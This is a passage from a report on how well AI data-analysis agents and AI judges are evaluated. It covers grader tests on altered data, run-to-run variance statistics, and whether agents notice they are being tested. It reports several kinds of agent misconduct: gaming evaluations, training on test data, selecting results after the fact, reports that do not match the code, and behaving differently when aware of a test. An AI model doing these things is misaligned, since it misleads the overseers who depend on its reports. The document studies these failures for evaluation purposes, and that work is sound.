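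An evaluator can detect this last kind of leak by testing the model on withheld data, where it performs worse than the inflated estimate. This test won't reveal the hospital's mistake if the withheld records also include length of stay, since that variable improves the predictions there too. The evaluator has to inspect the variables or remove the forbidden ones before scoring.

Systems that carry out whole research projects have shown similar faults. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The systems used test data during training, favoured easier benchmarks, misused metrics and selected results after the fact.

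### Can language models find these errors?

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly give the job to another language model. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models can recognise bad methods by giving them two versions of an experiment's design, the original from a published paper and a copy with a planted flaw, such as data leakage. Each model had to choose the original twice, with the two versions in the opposite order the second time.

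The best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in 86–88% of single comparisons, and they were right in both orders for 78–79% of the pairs. Random guessing would score 50% and 25%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 66% and 43%, so changing the order often changed its answer. Judging a transcript is probably harder, because the judge has no correct version to compare it with and must find the flaw among many commands.

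Judges seem to be better at finding blatant misconduct. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had models from three companies read five transcripts in which agents had gamed their evaluation, and the models reliably detected the gaming. But the sample is small, and a judge with only a 55% chance of catching each case would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

Automated judges also flag problems that don't exist. In *YouRA* (2026), people checked 270 problems that an automated judge had flagged in AI-written papers, and confirmed 203 of them. The judge was right about 90% of the methods it flagged as invented but only 52% of the citations it flagged as nonexistent. Because people checked only flagged problems, these results don't show how many the judge missed.

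### What a single run cannot establish

A judge could find every mistake in an analysis and still not know whether the agent's answer depended on the data. In their proof, Zhang and Li imagine two agents that behave identically on the original data. The proof applies to any grader that sees only the run on that data. Such a grader's score is some function $M(\tau, a, c^*)$ of the transcript $\tau$, the answer $a$ and the answer key $c^*$.

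The two agents share all of these, so they must get the same score, even if only one would follow the evidence if it were reversed. A more capable judge would not solve this problem, and neither would letting the judge read the agents' reasoning, because both agents could write the same reasoning.

Something similar happened on the question about PECAM1, a blood vessel marker. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave the same right answer, but only Haiku followed the reversal. Opus's transcript on the original file had looked like the work of a careful analyst.

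Transcripts are still useful for finding bad methods. A transcript shows whether a regression included the follow-up visits, so the evaluator can check this without changing the data.

The proof also does not rule out informed guesses. If paired tests had shown that agents with a certain style of analysis nearly always follow reversed evidence, seeing that style in a new transcript would be good evidence that the agent would do so too. But the evaluator would need those paired tests first, and might need to repeat them for new models.

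When an agent's answer is the direct output of a saved script, the evaluator can run the script on edited data, which takes less compute than running the agent again. This test shows whether the calculation responds to the data, but not whether the agent would have accepted a surprising result.

### A test of the graders

Zhang and Li used their edited data to test judges as well as agents. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol to score runs from 0 to 10. Each judge saw the question, the original answer key, the agent's final answer and a transcript with each message or output cut to its first 1,200 characters. Nobody told the judges that the data might have been edited.

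A good grader should give a higher score to a run that followed the reversed evidence than to one that didn't. Zhang and Li compared the scores in every possible pair of one run that followed the evidence and one that didn't. A pair counts as 1 if the run that followed the evidence scored higher, 0.5 if the two tied, and 0 if it scored lower. The average, which they call the flip AUC, is 100% for a perfect grader and 50% for one that scores at random.

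Suppose two runs followed the evidence and switched to PAX7, and a judge gave them scores of 3 and 7, while two others kept PECAM1 and received 7 and 8. Comparing each run that switched with each run that didn't gives one tie and three losses for the runs that switched. A tie counts as half a win, so the result is 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5%. If a better judge gave the runs that switched 6 and 8 and the others 3 and 7, the runs that switched would win three of the four comparisons, and the result would be 75%.

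The actual results were similar to these examples. The other columns show how much the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, when Zhang and Li edited the data without affecting the evidence and when they removed the evidence.

| Grader | Flip AUC | Change when evidence was kept | Change when evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 11% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Opus 5.5, standard instructions | 12% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
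| GPT-5.6-Sol, standard instructions | 10% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Opus 5.5, told to grade use of evidence | 83% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to grade use of evidence | 73% | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Even 11% overstates how well the benchmark score does. A run that follows the reversed evidence no longer matches the answer key, so it gets zero and can't score higher than any other run. The 11% must come from ties with runs that chose a third option or gave no answer.

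The language-model judges could have done better, because they saw analyses that contradicted the key, but under the standard instructions they sided with the key. The two judges' overall scores agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. So agreement between judges is not enough to show that they are right, even when they come from different companies.

A judge that relies on a wrong answer key, such as one of the four that Zhang and Li found, would penalise agents for analysing the data correctly.

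The better results came from a small change to the instructions, in which Zhang and Li told the judges to give an answer a low score if the agent's own analysis didn't support it, even if it matched the key. In one case, they had deleted the data on all cells from teeth with deep decay, then asked which gene was more active in those cells. Three agents noted that the cells were missing, but still gave the expected answer from general knowledge. Opus gave each answer 7 out of 10 under the standard instructions and 3 under the new ones.

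The new instructions made little difference to Opus's score on the synthetic DNA problem where an agent's estimate correctly changed sign but was too inaccurate to pass. Opus gave that run 2 out of 10 under the standard instructions and 3 under the new ones. Zhang and Li didn't compare the judges with human graders, so people might disagree with some of the new scores.

### Does the written explanation match the work?

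A judge relies partly on the agent's own account of its work, which is sometimes candid. After one reversal, Opus found that the gene HES1 showed little activity in the relevant cells but chose it anyway, "by ruling those out, not because the data show it". Opus got full marks on the benchmark, though its explanation showed that the data hadn't supported the answer.

Agents' self-reported confidence was less useful. On average, it fell from 90 out of 100 on the original data to 69 when the evidence was missing, but only to 77 when the evidence was reversed. The 77 average includes both runs that correctly followed the reversed evidence and runs that ignored it, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

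An agent can also run a sound analysis and then ignore the result. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) gave agents synthetic medical records and asked them to find the causes of a disease. Some agents ran an analysis but didn't mention the result in their explanation or change their list of candidates. A judge that gives credit for each analysis in the transcript would reward this work even though it had no visible effect on the answer. In the same study, three runs found exactly the right causes by very different reasoning.

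In longer reports, the description often differs from the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined automated judgments of papers written by AI research agents. The description did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks. Checks on where numbers came from failed 38% of the time, and checks for hard-coded values failed 1% of the time. When a paper cited a source that did not support a number, the number usually came from a different source and was rarely untraceable. The rates varied greatly between agents. GPT-6 Astra had no mismatches between description and code, while six of the nine agents had them in 56–84% of checks.

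Whether an evaluator grades the steps or the report can therefore change the result. The tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) have several stages, and sometimes the right decision is to stop because the data don't justify going further. On those tasks, agents passed 17% of the time when the benchmark graded their steps, but 50% when experts judged the meaning of their reports. One likely reason is that some agents ran an invalid analysis and then left it out of the report. The report may matter most to a reader who needs a safe conclusion, but a test of analytic skill should also count the invalid step.

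The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers can also leave out part of what caused the answer. Zhang and Li cite two studies, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), as evidence that written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer. To test this, an evaluator can add something to the prompt that changes the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

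Yang's labels would work well for such a test. Three agents reached different conclusions depending on whether the same exposure was called alcohol or vaccination, and Yang warns that the record may not show the beliefs behind such differences. An evaluator could read the reasoning from both sets of runs and count how often the agent mentions its prior beliefs about alcohol or vaccines. If the label changes the conclusion but the agent discusses only regression models, its written reasoning is missing something that affected the answer.

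## From a set of runs to a general claim

A transcript covers one run, and the same agent may do something different the next time. How far a result extends depends on what the evaluator repeats:

| What the evaluator repeats | What the result can then describe |
|---|---|
| Runs on one dataset | How this agent usually handles that dataset |
| Datasets from the same process | How it handles new data of the same kind |
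| Tasks | How it handles other questions |
| Prompts | How much depends on the wording and the information supplied |
| Harnesses | The model itself, and not only one model-harness pair |

Yang used ten tables for each label in the medical task, with five runs per table, so the percentages should roughly hold for new tables from the same generator. The percentages are weaker evidence about medical analysis in general, because every table concerns the same disease and the same few misleading variables. The main analysis also used only one wording per label.

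### How much one run can mislead

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, that required them to find and run a published specialist model. They varied the information in the prompt, the time limit, the language model and two other settings, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. The time limits were only 5 to 20 minutes, so agents with more time might finish more consistently.

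Among runs that made a real attempt, differences between the combinations explained 46% of the variation in scores. The other 54% came from repeating the same combination. The first figure is also the reliability $r$ of a single run, and averaging $k$ runs raises it to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With five runs, the reliability is about 0.81, which fits the team's advice to use about five.

Repeated runs can also produce the same score and still be misleading. In a pilot for StemBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.327 on autism classification in all three runs at medium reasoning effort, and zero in all three at high effort. Testing only one setting would have made the result look stable. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, the information in the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did, although Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the time limit. A score obtained with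 one prompt therefore may not hold for the same agent with a different prompt.

### Fifty runs from ten datasets

Suppose an agent analyses ten datasets five times each and answers "yes" in 25 of the 50 runs. Each run could be like a coin toss, or the agent could always answer "yes" on five of the datasets and never on the others. In the second case, the four extra runs on each dataset added nothing, and the evaluator effectively has ten observations.

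Most cases lie somewhere in between. With $m$ datasets and $k$ runs on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between datasets and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs on the same dataset. Extra runs shrink only the second term, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains for tasks and trials. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between datasets, the effective number of observations is

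$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For the 50 runs with 25 "yes" answers, this gives:

| Share of variance between datasets, $\rho$ | Effective observations | Approximate 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 0.2 | 28 | ±19 points |
| 0.5 | 17 | ±24 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 points |

If $\rho$ is 0.5, these ten datasets can provide at most 20 effective observations, no matter how many runs are done on each. Fifty datasets with one run each would provide 50, but the evaluator couldn't tell whether the results varied because the agent was inconsistent or because the datasets differed.

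Yang's largest gaps would still be clear after this correction. GLM-5.2 answered "yes" in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with ten observations per label. The smaller changes are less certain; with $\rho$ at 0.2, for instance, GLM-5.2's rise from 12% to 28% after Yang clarified the question would no longer clearly exceed chance. Both versions of the question used the same tables, so comparing the answers table by table could recover some precision.

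The correction can be large. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs by GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The agent got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. These counts imply a $\rho$ of about 0.93, so the 250 runs carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

The formula comes from survey sampling. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses it to explain why evaluators shouldn't treat repeated answers to one question as separate observations. It cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, a correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one. In such a case, 900 answers give a less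 precise estimate than 100 independent ones would.

### What twelve tasks reveal about eight models

StemBench tests eight models on twelve tasks, which gives 96 average scores. Avanesyan and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variation in these scores to differences between tasks and 11.5% to differences between models. The remaining 28.0% is variation that neither explains alone. It includes particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, but also chance, since each average comes from only three runs.

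The 60.5% matters a lot for an absolute score, because an evaluator who chose easier tasks would report much higher scores for every model. It matters less for a ranking, because every model faces the same tasks and a hard one lowers all their scores. For a ranking, the important comparison is between the 11.5% and the 28.0%.

After allowing for the number of models and tasks, these shares imply that the remaining variance is about 3.4 times the variance between models. A ranking from $n$ similar tasks then has a reliability of roughly

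$$R = \frac{n}{n+3.4}$$

on the scale where 1 is perfect. That is 0.23 for one task, 0.54 for four and 0.78 for all twelve. Reaching 0.9 would take about 31 tasks. These estimates assume that new tasks would resemble the existing ones and that each model again has three runs in the same harness.

The individual results look as unstable as this suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest average in particle physics without leading on any single task. Claude Opus 5 leads on five of the twelve tasks but doesn't have the highest average in any of the three fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest overall average, 0.16 above Opus in second place. More than half of that lead comes from one task, identifying the equations behind simulated brain activity, where Gemini scored 1.00 and Opus zero. Treating the twelve tasks as a sample gives a 95% interval for the lead of about −0.09 to 0.40, so a different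 set of tasks could plausibly have put Opus ahead.

More runs would also help. On the particle-physics tasks, six of the eight models averaged between 0.63 and 0.71 in their best run on each task, but between 0.32 and 0.60 over all runs. Much of the difference between these models therefore comes from how often they fail, and three runs are too few to measure a failure rate well. Sessions on HEP-Ex-Bench varied just as widely.

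An evaluator with a fixed budget can also draw tasks from more varied sources. Hardy and colleagues estimate that drawing the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Resampling whole tasks

An uncertainty interval can be narrow because it leaves out a source of uncertainty that matters to the reader. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports three runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5 on each of 26 engineering tasks. Resampling the runs while keeping the tasks fixed gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score. This is a good estimate of the average if someone ran the same 26 tasks again, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

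To include variation between tasks, the evaluator can draw 26 tasks at random from the 26, allowing repeats, and average the scores from all the runs of each task drawn. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If the task scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.43, roughly eleven times as wide as the published one. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) found that variation between tasks can make up most of the uncertainty in an average score on language benchmarks.

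An evaluator comparing two agents should use the same draw of tasks for both, so that a hard task counts equally against each. If several tasks share a source, it is better to draw sources than individual tasks. For example, Zhang and Li's 18 questions come from 13 studies, and an agent's results on two questions about the same cells may be correlated.

Even this method gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the method needs about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time. Yang's ten datasets and StemBench's twelve tasks are both well below 50.

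### How real work differs

Statistics can extend a result to similar tasks in the same kind of sandbox. An agent's everyday work differs from these tests in several ways, some of which would raise the result and some of which would lower it.

In most of these tests, the agent works through a single session and nobody objects to its choices. A knowledgeable user might catch some errors, so the tests may overstate how many would remain in practice. But a user who wants a particular answer can make the analysis worse, as Claude Code's response suggests when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it for supporting results. No study found for this report directly compares tasks like Yang's with and without a real user.

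Test files are also unusually clean. The agent typically gets a few relevant tables and an accurate codebook, whereas a company may have several tables with similar names and no record of which is current. This probably makes agents look better than they would at work. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) describes a way to test this by adding decoys, such as a dataset labeled as six months of records that holds only two weeks. *SynthCorp* (2026) generates artificial company databases where the agent must work out which tables are authoritative and what the business terms mean.

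*DSAgentBench* has agents carry out 275 data-science tasks with notebooks, browsers and databases on a full computer. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 56.7%. Newer models would probably do better, and some failures came from operating the computer rather than from analysing data, so the score doesn't measure how much messy files affect performance.

A test question normally has an answer, and the evaluator has supplied what the agent needs to find it. Agents may learn to rely on this. One of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks had astronomy questions that the language models could answer better alone than with the specialist model in the sandbox. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69% accuracy, while a language model answering directly scored 97%. The agents may have assumed that the specialist must be better, or may never have tested answering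 without it. Either habit would do more harm at work, where people often supply the wrong data for a question. A single answer key can also make agents look worse than they are, because real questions often have several defensible answers.

Working without colleagues or literature probably lowers an agent's scores on tasks that need a formula it only partly remembers. The effect on biased reasoning is harder to predict. A colleague might notice a bad adjustment, but an agent that could read about vaccine safety might become even more reluctant to report harm. The closest evidence comes from Gao and Xiao's financial study, where written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed how much the results varied, though human colleagues might have more influence.

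Finally, synthetic data may contain a trap that the evaluator planted, as Yang's medical records do. Claude Opus 4.8 fell into that trap in 66% of vaccine runs. If only one real analysis in ten contained a similar trap, and the agent fell into it equally often, the error would affect about 7% of analyses. But real data contain traps that nobody planned or described in a codebook, and agents may miss those more often.

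Comparing synthetic data with real data can show how realistic the synthetic data are. *SynthCorp* compares its banking tables with records from a real Czech bank, but its designers consider realistic values much less important than a realistic arrangement of tables. *SynAE* (2026) notes that evaluators of tool-using agents usually skip systematic checks of this kind. Even a close match in averages and correlations wouldn't show that the planted problem is as common in real records as in the synthetic ones.

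### Agents that recognise a test

A test also loses value if the agent recognizes it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". None of the 2026 measurements of it found so far cover data-analysis tasks, so the evidence comes from other kinds of tests.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, counted how often the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in its reasoning that a prompt looked like a test question. The rate was 35% to 45% on three question-and-answer benchmarks, less than 5% on two agent benchmarks, and 7.5% on real conversations with users. Longer agent tasks may look less like exams, but both agent benchmarks test for harmful behaviour, and neither resembles analysing a health table.

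These rates are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the Institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Asking may itself prompt the suspicion, so each model's true rate during the task could lie anywhere between its two figures.

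Studies of models' internal activity haven't produced a reliable way to tell when a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal signals in six models that partly separated test prompts from real conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the signals hardly predicted which responses did. The signals may partly reflect differences in style, since the test prompts and the conversations came from different sources. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a special symbol when it recognised a test, and none of the detection methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

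It is also unclear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues summarise studies in which models that recognised a test often behaved more safely, and another in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. Most of this work concerns safety, where a model might have a reason to look good. In a test of analytic skill, an agent that recognises the test might check its work more carefully, and so perform better than it would in ordinary use.

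Some data-analysis tests are obviously tests. The StemBench prompt tells agents to "maximize the scientific score". Yang's prompt is more realistic and describes the records as coming from a regional health system, but its strict answer format could still reveal that the task is a test.

In Yang's study, an agent's recognition that it is being tested could make the gap between alcohol and vaccination smaller or larger than it would be in real use. An agent that suspects a planted effect might trust the table more than it would trust real records and report harm from vaccination because that seems to be the expected answer, which would shrink the gap. Another agent might take the vaccine version for a test of whether it spreads medical misinformation and answer "no" for that reason, which would widen the gap.

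An evaluator could check for this by adding one sentence to the prompt, telling some agents that a hospital will use the result and others that the task is an exercise. The data and question would stay the same. If the choice of variables or the gap between labels changed, the test results would be a poor guide to ordinary work. Finding no change would be weaker evidence that the results carry over, because an agent might not believe the sentence about the hospital.
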